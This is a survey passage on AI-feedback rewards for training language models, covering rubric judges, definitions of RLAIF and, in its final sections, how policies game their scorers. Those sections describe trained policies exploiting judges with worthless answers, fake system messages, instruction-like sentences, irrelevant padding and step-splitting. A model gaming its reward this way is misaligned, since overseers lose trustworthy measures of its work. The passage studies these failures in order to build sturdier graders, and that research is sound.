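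Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula with fixed weights combines the results. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall. The fixed weights in the explicit version make it easier to trace where a reward came from, but they are difficult to tune. With 16 answers per question, the explicit version also needs between 112 and 320 verdicts for each one, compared with 16 for the implicit version.

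One experiment helps show where the benefit comes from. The researchers trained policies with different guidance for the judge and tested them on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against physician-written rubrics.

| What the judge had when it gave its score from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
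| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from the knowledge it gives the judge, and putting that knowledge in a checklist adds less. Consistent with this, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

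GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the policies in the main experiments, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting the policies to that judge. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers. Training with rubrics beat training with unguided scores by up to 7 per cent in relative terms on that test, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

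Running a judge throughout training has become affordable, at least on a small scale. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the policy goes through 2,560 prompts three times and writes eight answers to each prompt on every pass, so the judge assesses 61,440 answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost about $12 in total for a smaller run, with 402 prompts divided between training and validation. In that run, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while the policy still failed some criteria about content and facts.

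### How much guidelines improve a judge

Sun, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) measure how written guidance affects a judge's scores in *SAVeR²*. They train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to handle harmful requests safely. A judge gives separate scores for whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The reward is the sum of these four scores.

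For every prompt, a second language model writes guidelines for the judge. The guidelines cover what safe reasoning about the request should include, harmful content that might appear, and safe advice that an answer could give. Sun and colleagues also had people score responses, and measured the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Guidelines reduced GPT-4o's average error by 36 per cent, from 0.1581 to 0.1006. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller judge, the error fell by 28 per cent, from 0.2789 to 0.2011. The small judge improved more in absolute terms, but even with guidelines it was less accurate than GPT-4o without them. Sun and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for these figures. The guidelines are closer to an answer key than to general principles, so the result supports detailed, prompt-specific guidance but doesn't show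 that a short constitution would help as much.

In a separate check, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on 90 to 94 per cent of verdicts across the four qualities. Sun and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't rule out systematic bias in the judge.

The difference in accuracy between the judges had little effect on the policy. A model with 7 billion parameters began with an average safety score of 52.6 per cent on two sets of harmful requests. It reached 97.5 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 98.7 per cent with GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 72.5 per cent when it answered the same requests itself, so a model can evidently recognise unsafe answers that it would sometimes give. Both trained policies scored so close to 100 per cent, though, that these tests are a poor measure of how much a more accurate judge helps.

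### Judges that write their own principles

The judges in all these methods are given their criteria, but a generative reward model, which is a language model that produces text before it produces a score, can write its own. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a prompt and one or more responses, the model writes principles suited to that prompt, critiques the responses under those principles, and then scores them.

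Because the text varies between attempts, developers can run the model several times and combine the results by voting. They can also use another model to filter out poor attempts before the vote. With enough attempts, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model outperformed larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on tests of reward models. However, every extra attempt adds to the computation needed for each reward.

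The model is trained on examples whose correct verdict is already known. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains that the model first generates many sets of principles and critiques for these examples, to be used for fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then improves its judgements. The principles are still in plain language, so a person can read them afterwards. But nobody chose them in advance, so developers control the criteria mainly through the verdicts in the training data, much as they do with a preference model.

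### What the laboratories report

Several large developers say they use rewards of this kind. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a generative reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers list criteria for chat and role-play, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey describes such practices as often only partly documented.

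In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and plans to keep using them. It considers them a poor fit for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and it warns that handing safety checks to an AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases. As a remedy, it suggests combining the rules with human feedback.

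Deliberative alignment, a later OpenAI method, uses written safety specifications to train the model as well as to score its outputs. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples that teach it what the specifications say and how to reason about them. During reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the same specifications then supplies part of the reward.

Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says it uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". A preference model could learn from these rankings, but Anthropic doesn't say whether one does, or whether Claude scores responses during reinforcement learning.

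OpenAI and Anthropic have moved toward different ways of writing principles. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy into small propositions because language models classify these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains its reasons, because it thinks explanations help a model act well in situations nobody foresaw, though it keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's argument is about grading answers consistently, and Anthropic's is mainly about how Claude should behave, so a developer could accept both by training the model on the reasons and giving the judge a checklist.

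## What "AI feedback" means, tested on hard cases

A judge model that follows a constitution gives AI feedback by any definition. It is much less settled whether a toxicity classifier does, and part of the confusion comes from the paper that introduced the term.

### How the term spread

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues introduced the terms "Constitutional AI" and "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". They replaced human preferences for harmlessness with AI feedback, "where the AI evaluates responses according to a set of constitutional principles". The quoted clause could be part of the definition, which would mean that AI feedback requires written principles, or it could just describe one experiment, so that any AI doing a human labeller's job would qualify.

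The paper is clearer about the word "feedback". Bai and colleagues call the judge the "feedback model", so the feedback is its choice between two responses. "Human feedback" likewise means people's comparisons rather than the scores the policy trains on.

In *Beyond human data*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert complains that the launch of RLAIF and Constitutional AI confused people, and that the two new names came to mean the same thing. If research had followed its usual order, a paper on RLAIF would have come first, with Constitutional AI as a later application.

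The post also proposes a wider name, "reinforcement learning from computational feedback", for training on any computed measure of success. Lambert's examples include unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial. Another is Andrew Carr's "privacy feedback" project, which used a program that spots names in text to train a model not to disclose sensitive information.

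Researchers who took their rewards from classifiers chose their own terms. Roit and colleagues called their method reinforcement learning from "entailment feedback", and Ziegenbein and colleagues used "machine feedback". Both groups wrote after the term RLAIF had appeared, but they compare their methods with RLHF rather than RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues list the entailment work as a related technique, not as a case of RLAIF, although Johan Ferret worked on both papers.

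Unit tests now usually come under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term for which Liu, Shi and Sun cite a 2025 paper by Lambert and others. Lambert's account of AI feedback has also shifted, from mostly the score in the 2023 post to mostly the data behind it in the RLHF book. In the book's November 2026 version, Lambert describes AI feedback as "using AI to augment or generate data explaining the quality of a certain input".

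### Three definitions

On the broad definition, any reward that a model computes is AI feedback. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) describe RLAIF even more broadly in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, writing that it "leverages pre-trained models or rule-based systems to provide rewards".

Their own system trains a model to write comments on changes to code. In one version, the reward measures how close a comment is in meaning to the one a human reviewer wrote. In another, a second model edits the code in response to the comment, and the reward depends on how well those edits match the ones programmers made. Neither version uses a model to rate the comment's quality, yet both rewards fit this description of RLAIF.

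The replacement definition requires an AI to supply judgements that a person would otherwise have supplied. Most surveys use some version of it. Liu, Shi and Sun write

P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

for the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x, and they describe RLAIF as putting P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) in its place. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise locates the difference between RLHF and RLAIF in the source of the feedback. Lee and colleagues add a condition, which is that the AI should be an "off-the-shelf" language model, "not fine-tuned for a specific downstream task".

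Even within this group, usage varies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the subject, uses "LLM as judge" for a language model that predicts preferences, and introduces "RLAIF" for one that gives the reward directly. Lee and colleagues treat preference labels as the standard form of RLAIF and direct scores as the variant.

Under the written-principles definition, feedback counts as AI feedback only if a general language model assesses the outputs against written criteria. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) introduces RLAIF in roughly this way, with a critic model that receives a constitution. "Judge reward" is another term for this kind of feedback. Other surveys treat the principles as optional. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance,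 describes Constitutional AI as a structured variant of RLAIF, which implies that RLAIF does not require a constitution.

### Should every model's score count?

Under the broad definition, a toxicity classifier counts as AI feedback because it is an AI system by any ordinary standard and training feeds its output back to the policy. In an Interconnects post, Lambert grants that AI feedback is subtle, "but if we squint it is just another learned function". Someone who designs reinforcement-learning algorithms may have no reason to care which kind of function it is.

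But all RLHF would then be RLAIF, because its reward also comes from a trained model, as Bai and colleagues note. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* would be comparing a method with itself.

A defender of the broad definition could accept this and say the two differ only in degree. Bai and colleagues lean this way when they describe RLHF as a step towards "scaled supervision", in which AI helps a small amount of human oversight go further, and compare the human input that each method needs. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of preference labels, while their own method uses about ten principles and a few worked examples to teach harmlessness. But this comparison depends on how much judging people did, which is not part of the broad definition.

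The defender could also argue that preference models are an exception because developers build them specifically for the policy, whereas a sentiment classifier already existed. But then, oddly, a developer who reused last year's preference model on a new policy would turn human feedback into AI feedback without changing any labels.

The broad definition also includes methods that people don't usually call RLAIF. A reader who commented on Lambert's post asked how RLAIF differs from a generative adversarial network, in which one model generates samples and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. The reader pointed out that the discriminator keeps learning alongside the generator, but this makes no difference if any model's score counts as AI feedback.

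### Should human labels rule a classifier out?

People make the judgements when they label texts as toxic, and a classifier trained on those labels extends the judgements to new texts. A preference model does the same with people's comparisons. So if RLHF counts as human feedback because people supplied its labels, feedback from a classifier trained on human labels does too, even though those people were labelling for another task. Ziegenbein and colleagues present this reuse of labels as an advantage of their method, since classifiers that have learned "from human labels" are available for many purposes.

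The source of the labels may also affect the kind of errors they contain. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* represents the two cases as

R_human(x) = R\*(x) + ε and R_AI(x) = R\*(x) + δ(x)

where R\* is the true value of an output, ε is random noise that averages zero, and δ(x) is a systematic bias, such as a taste for long answers. If 100 people independently rate an output, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's error. Asking an AI 100 times leaves δ(x) as it was. Lambert's book offers a similar rule of thumb, that human data is noisy with little bias and AI data is the reverse.

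The formula understates the biases that people share. Bai and colleagues report that their earlier assistants learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would have reinforced this evasiveness. Knowing who supplied the labels therefore helps a developer decide which biases to look for, but it doesn't show that the labels are unbiased.

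A more serious objection to excluding these classifiers is that judge models learned from people too. A language model's knowledge of harm comes largely from human writing, and many judges were also trained on human preferences. Bai and colleagues' step-by-step judge, for example, was a chatbot trained by RLHF. It would be inconsistent to reject a classifier for its human labels and accept this chatbot without explaining the difference.

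The chatbot's trainers compared answers for helpfulness, so it still had to work out for itself which answer was less harmful, whereas a toxicity classifier's trainers had already judged toxicity. A workable rule is to find who or what last applied the criterion to examples to produce labels or scores. For the chatbot's verdicts, that is the chatbot, and for an ordinary toxicity classifier, it is the human labellers.

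This rule suits the judges of 2022 better than those of 2026. According to Lambert's book, developers now train leading language models extensively for judging. Some of that training presumably involves human verdicts on harm. The training also makes it harder to apply Lee and colleagues' condition that the judge should not have been fine-tuned for a specific task. The book lists several models built only to evaluate answers, including Prometheus and Auto-J. They assess a wide range of qualities but were trained specifically to do so, so whether they are "off-the-shelf" depends on whether judging counts as a single task.

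### Labels at second hand

The replacement definition also has a gap, because a classifier can replace the person who compares outputs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* lists "specialized classifiers targeting toxicity, bias, or factual inaccuracies" among the evaluators in RLAIF, alongside general models such as GPT-4. It describes a pipeline that uses the evaluators' scores to train a reward model. In this pipeline, the classifier replaces a human labeller, even if people labelled its own training data.

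In 2019, three years before the term RLAIF existed, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a simulated labeller and trained a preference model on its choices. Another run used the classifier's scores directly. Both runs aimed at the same target, so it would be strange to call only the first one AI feedback.

Tracing the labels back to their origin avoids the problem. In both runs, the criterion came from labelled Amazon reviews, and adding a preference model in between did not change it. But this approach excludes some methods that surveys describe as RLAIF. A writer who follows the *Technical Survey* instead would count Ziegler and colleagues' simulated labeller as AI feedback, but not the direct use of the classifier.

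### Eight cases

The table below applies the tracing rule to eight scorers. The second column names whoever applied the criterion to examples or, for scorers that need no labels, to the policy's outputs.

| Scorer | Who supplied the judgements | Where the criterion is stated | Breadth of the task | Frozen while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier trained on human labels | People | In any instructions to labellers, otherwise only implied by the labels | One quality | Yes |
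| RLHF preference model | People | In instructions to labellers, otherwise only implied by their choices | Overall quality of answers | Yes, but developers may retrain it between rounds |
| Constitutional AI's preference model | A judge model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | In 16 principles for harmlessness, in people's instructions and choices for helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Yes, but developers could retrain it between rounds |
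| Small toxicity classifier trained on a general language model's labels | The general model | In the general model's prompt | One quality | Yes |
| Entailment model that writes "1" or "0" | People | In instructions to labellers, otherwise only implied by the labels | One relation between two texts | Yes |
| General language model asked "Is this toxic?" | The model itself | In one word of the prompt | One question, though the model can answer others | Usually |
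| Rule-based grader that uses a language model | The model itself | In a written policy, split into propositions | Many points of content and tone | Yes |
| Unit tests | Nobody, since the computer runs the code | In the test code | One piece of software | It has no weights to freeze |

Each definition then gives these answers to the question of whether the reward is AI feedback:

| Scorer | Broad | Replacement | Written principles |
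|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier trained on human labels | Yes | No | No |
| RLHF preference model | Yes | No | No |
| Constitutional AI's preference model | Yes | For harmlessness | For harmlessness |
| Small toxicity classifier trained on a general model's labels | Yes | Yes | Only if the labelling prompt contained principles |
| Entailment model | Yes | No | No |
| General model asked "Is this toxic?" | Yes | Yes | No |
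| Rule-based grader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit tests | Only if rule-based programs count | No | No |

Constitutional AI's preference model only partly counts as AI feedback, because Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness. They call the result a "hybrid". Many pipelines now mix human and AI feedback, and Lambert's book describes research in which people label the difficult examples and an AI labels the rest. For these mixtures, stating the proportions and which qualities each source covered is more informative than arguing over whether the whole pipeline is RLAIF.

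The small toxicity classifier trained on machine-made labels is the hardest case for treating "classifier" and "AI feedback" as opposites. It is trained much like Constitutional AI's preference model. In both cases, a general model judges a set of texts, and a second model learns to reproduce those judgments. However, the classifier learns from labels on single texts instead of comparisons, and it judges only toxicity.

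Such scorers already exist. Larger Qwen models supplied many of the labels for Qwen's guard model, and Gemini labelled the data for Prasad and colleagues' probes. The replacement definition depends on whether people or a model did the labelling, but a developer who downloads one of these scorers may not be able to tell from the files.

The general model asked "Is this toxic?" meets only one of the two narrower definitions. It makes the judgement itself, but its prompt doesn't explain what toxicity is, so it relies on the meaning it learned in training. If the question itself counted as a written principle, so would something in every prompt, and the written-principles definition would exclude almost nothing.

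Lee and colleagues tested something close to this case. In their "Base" prompt, they essentially asked the judge which response is better, while their "Detailed" prompt resembles the instructions given to human raters. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which their largest judge agreed with people when prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
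|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |

The instructions made a difference of at most 1.3 points, and for helpfulness the judge did slightly worse with them. Lee and colleagues treat both prompts as RLAIF, which is sensible because the results differ so little, but the written-principles definition would put them in different categories. Written criteria can matter much more when they are specific, as Sun and colleagues found with guidelines for each prompt.

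The rule-based grader clearly counts as AI feedback despite its name. A language model applies the rules, so the grader has little in common with the "rule-based systems" that Ben Sghaier and colleagues mention. Mu and colleagues describe their approach as "AI-feedback based". People's labels helped to tune the grader's prompts, but the grader makes every judgement that goes into the reward.

Unit tests count as AI feedback only on the loosest reading. Even within a single task, though, the classification can depend on what grades the answers. Liu, Shi and Sun count it as AI feedback when GPT-4o marks medical answers right or wrong, but would count it as RLVR if a program checked the answers. If a language model wrote the unit tests, an AI would have supplied the criterion, but running the code would still determine whether the policy met it.

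### Frozen weights and text output

Nearly all the scorers in the table are frozen while the policy trains, including the rule-based grader, which is AI feedback under every definition. So whether a scorer's weights are frozen doesn't determine whether it counts as AI feedback.

Whether a scorer is retrained also doesn't determine whether it counts as AI feedback. Bai and colleagues suggest updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the policy changes, and they had already found such updates valuable with human feedback. An updated preference model is still human feedback if people supply the updates and AI feedback if a judge does. If freezing marked the boundary, a scorer would change category whenever its developers resumed training it.

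Text output fails as a test for a different reason. Roit and colleagues' entailment classifier is a large language model that outputs "1" if a summary follows from the article and "0" if it doesn't. The reward is the log-probability of "1". This is very close in form to Lee and colleagues' procedure, in which the judge sees two responses and the program looks up the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2".

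The resemblance goes down to the arithmetic. A language model computes a logit z for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Lee and colleagues divide the probability of "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "2". The total cancels, which leaves

e^(z₁)/(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂))) = σ(z₁ − z₂)

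A classifier with two labels computes its probability the same way, from the logits for "neutral" and "toxic". So a judge is a two-label classifier when it answers with a single token.

A scorer can provide AI feedback without writing any text. Constitutional AI's preference model, for example, only outputs a number. A scorer's size doesn't determine whether it provides AI feedback either. The entailment classifier uses the 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 model, so it is larger than the 7-billion-parameter judge in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Nor does the scorer have to be a different model from the policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained policy's answers to those of a baseline model 66 per cent of the time.

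The more useful test is to change the question. If a developer rewrites a judge's prompt to ask about politeness instead of accuracy, its verdicts should change accordingly. An entailment classifier given the same instruction would most likely check it for entailment like any other text, because it was trained for only that task. The word "fixed" therefore refers to the classifier's criterion. A judge's weights can also be frozen, but its criterion is part of the input.

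Constitutional AI's preference model behaves like a classifier on this test, because developers can't change how it scores by rewording a principle. The test shows how a developer can change a scorer, but not who supplied its judgements.

### When a fixed classifier counts

Under the broad definition, a fixed classifier always gives AI feedback. Under the replacement definition, it does so if an AI supplied the labels it was trained on. Those who follow the *Technical Survey* would also count it if it labels the data for a reward model. Under the written-principles definition, it counts only if a general model produced its training labels using written criteria. The classifiers in Hugging Face's tutorial and in Roit and colleagues' experiments would count only under the broad definition.

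The broad definition is convenient for people who build training software or study optimisation, because their work applies to any scorer. Lambert's term "computational feedback" suits their work better than "AI feedback", since it includes unit tests and doesn't imply that an AI has weighed up the output.

The replacement definition is the right one for questions about human labour. According to Lambert's book, a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and an AI label costs under one cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. A ready-made classifier also saves the developer this money, but only because someone else has already paid for the labels.

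The written-principles definition is the most useful one for asking who chose the criteria and how easily a developer can revise them. But it is too narrow as a general definition of RLAIF, because it leaves out much of what Lee and colleagues did under that name.

The replacement definition is the best candidate for the general meaning. It matches the change that Bai and colleagues made to RLHF, agrees with most of the surveys, and keeps the two methods distinct. Its main weakness is that applying it requires knowing where the labels came from, which developers don't always publish. Writers can state the source with a phrase such as "a toxicity classifier trained on human labels", so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

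## Exploitability: how each kind of reward is gamed

Whether a judge model is harder to game than a narrow classifier depends a lot on what the scorer has to check. In the most direct comparison of the two designs, the scorers that worked like classifiers were much harder to game, but experiments on other tasks suggest the opposite. A judge model has the advantage of being able to assess what a text means. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment classifier gave gibberish a near-perfect score, while a current language model would almost certainly detect that the text was not a cheerful story.

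### How each scorer goes wrong

A narrow classifier measures only what it was trained to detect, so other qualities can deteriorate without lowering the policy's reward. The chatbot trained with Qwen's guard model, for example, learned to refuse nearly every prompt. A classifier can also be confidently wrong about text unlike its training data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

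A judge reads the policy's answer in the same prompt as its own instructions, and it often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The answer can therefore influence both the reasoning and the verdict. For example, an answer might contain a sentence that looks like an instruction to the judge. If the policy produces such a sentence by chance and receives a high reward, training makes the sentence more common, so the policy doesn't have to plan this.

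Judges also have systematic biases, such as the preference for long answers mentioned earlier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as training that raises the biased part of a judge's score instead of the part that reflects quality. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two parts. It can't do so with a classifier's score either, though different features of the text would bias that score.

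### A test on mathematical answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly compares verifiers, which check whether a policy's final answer to a maths problem matches a reference answer. Verifiers with hand-written rules hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 14 per cent of correct ones, for instance because the policy wrote 45° where the reference has π/4. Developers use language models to catch these cases.

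Most of the verifiers in the comparison are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Some are general models with a suitable prompt, and others had extra training in checking answers. The exception is xVerify, a discriminative verifier that was also trained to check answers but gives its verdict directly.

Huang and colleagues tested each verifier with 13 types of worthless answer to 471 problems. These included stray punctuation, random characters, bare claims to be correct and fake system messages. The table gives the percentage of these answers that selected verifiers accepted, on average and for the most successful type.

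| Verifier | Trained to check answers? | Writes reasoning first? | Average accepted (%) | Most successful type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | Yes | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | Yes | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | Yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | Yes | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | Yes | 12.0 | 37.8 |
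| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | No | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter maths model accepted ten times as many worthless answers as the general model of the same size. The smaller xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was harder to fool than either.

R1-Distill-Verifier is the DeepSeek model in the row above it, fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On real answers that the rules had failed to accept, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recognised from 0.49 to 0.62. Fine-tuning also made the model easier to fool, so a developer who chose between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the more exploitable one.

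The training runs confirmed this. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the verifier checked only answers that the rules had rejected. GPT-4o marked a sample of answers at each checkpoint to check the reward. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply, because the policy had begun to output single symbols and long strings of nonsense. Even at its best checkpoint, this policy averaged 55.6 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone and 57.3 for the verifier without fine-tuning. In a similar run on science questions, the policy scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

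Huang and colleagues then ran the same training with xVerify-3B. The reward never differed from GPT-4o's marks by more than 0.004, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.9 per cent at step 50 to 21.7 per cent at step 550.

They suggest two reasons for xVerify's robustness. It writes no reasoning that a misleading answer could distort, and training to separate right answers from wrong ones may have taught it to ignore style. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors. General-Verifier was also trained to check answers but writes reasoning first, and its 7.7 per cent gives some support to the first reason, though its training data may have differed in other ways. xVerify is itself a fine-tuned language model, so the result is best read as evidence that short, direct verdicts from a specialised model are robust.

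The result has a narrow scope because the verifier only checks whether two expressions are equal, and it has a reference answer to compare against. Everything a specialised verifier ignores is irrelevant to that task. When conduct is judged against principles, there is no reference answer, and much of what a narrow classifier ignores matters. A toxicity classifier might resist all 13 tricks and still give a high score to the friendly advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi.

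Scorers that output only a number do worse on open-ended answers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight preference models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to earn an undeserved score. The models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On one kind of alteration, a model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration.

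*Echo-N1* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model for empathetic conversation. A policy trained on a preference model's scores hacked them severely, while training with a generative reward model stayed stable. But the generative model was built for empathy, so its advantage may have come from its training data as much as from its design.

### Which weakness the policy finds

One result in Huang and colleagues' study is puzzling. The DeepSeek model without fine-tuning accepted 12 per cent of the worthless answers, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases with a quantity they call exposure:

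exposure = N · p · FPR

The expected number of undeserved rewards from a trick per training step is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers the policy writes per step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of those answers it accepts. If the policy writes 256 answers per step and uses the trick in 2 per cent of them, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the policy gets about three undeserved rewards per step. A trick that the policy never uses produces no reward, even if the judge would always accept it.

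Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers from Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter policy matched one of 14 known tricks. The researchers so fine-tuned the policy on data that contained the tricks in different proportions, then trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure, whereas predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right trick in only six.

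The policy never exploited xVerify. On hard problems, it exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the version without fine-tuning in one of three. It exploited no judge on easy problems. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when the other answers fail. As a result, training reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

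Newer judges are much harder to fool with these tricks. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted only two of the 14, one on 1.5 per cent of problems and the other on 0.4 per cent. But all 14 were already known, and a more capable policy may find others.

### When a judge grades the wrong thing

Some policies game the reward with coherent text. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check mathematical solutions step by step and used its final verdict as the reward. In early runs, the policy learned to add unrelated material, which the reward model graded instead of the real solution. Rewards reached the maximum while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

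The remedy was an ordinary program that gives no reward to an answer in the wrong format. With this check, the best policy averaged 47.4 per cent on six maths benchmarks, against 43.9 per cent for a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. So a judge that a policy can exploit completely may still provide a very good reward once developers block the exploit.

Rahman and colleagues also found exploits in the formulas that turned verdicts into rewards. When part of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. Another formula divided the credit by the number of steps, so the policy wrote the whole solution as one step.

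In *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposed research ideas and a judge compared each one with the abstract of a published paper on the same question. Some outputs left out the idea, but the judge filled it in from the abstract in its own reasoning, found that it matched and gave full reward. A classifier that writes no reasoning could not have made this mistake.

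Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty judge prompts before settling on a system in which two models debate the match and a third decides. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, precision (the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward) rose from 0.85 with a single judge to 1.00 with this system. They used the same examples to compare designs, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the system would do against a policy that trained on it for longer.

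A judge can also be too generous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two judges of medical and scientific answers with a panel of three stronger models. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. Every 25 iterations, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge newly counted as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

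Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer didn't make, or gave credit to answers that were only roughly on topic. A policy can exploit this leniency with fluent, relevant text, which is much harder to notice than a stray symbol.

### Over-optimisation

A frozen scorer can also fail gradually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens with preference models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score as the ground truth.

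The true score first rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The true score closely followed

true score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants for a given scorer. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score is back to zero, with all the gains undone, at log d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

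Larger scorers had about the same a and a smaller b, so the peak was later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many comparisons a run needs.

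Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose a scorer reports true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. True quality then keeps rising with the score, on average by half as much. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the scorer's training data.

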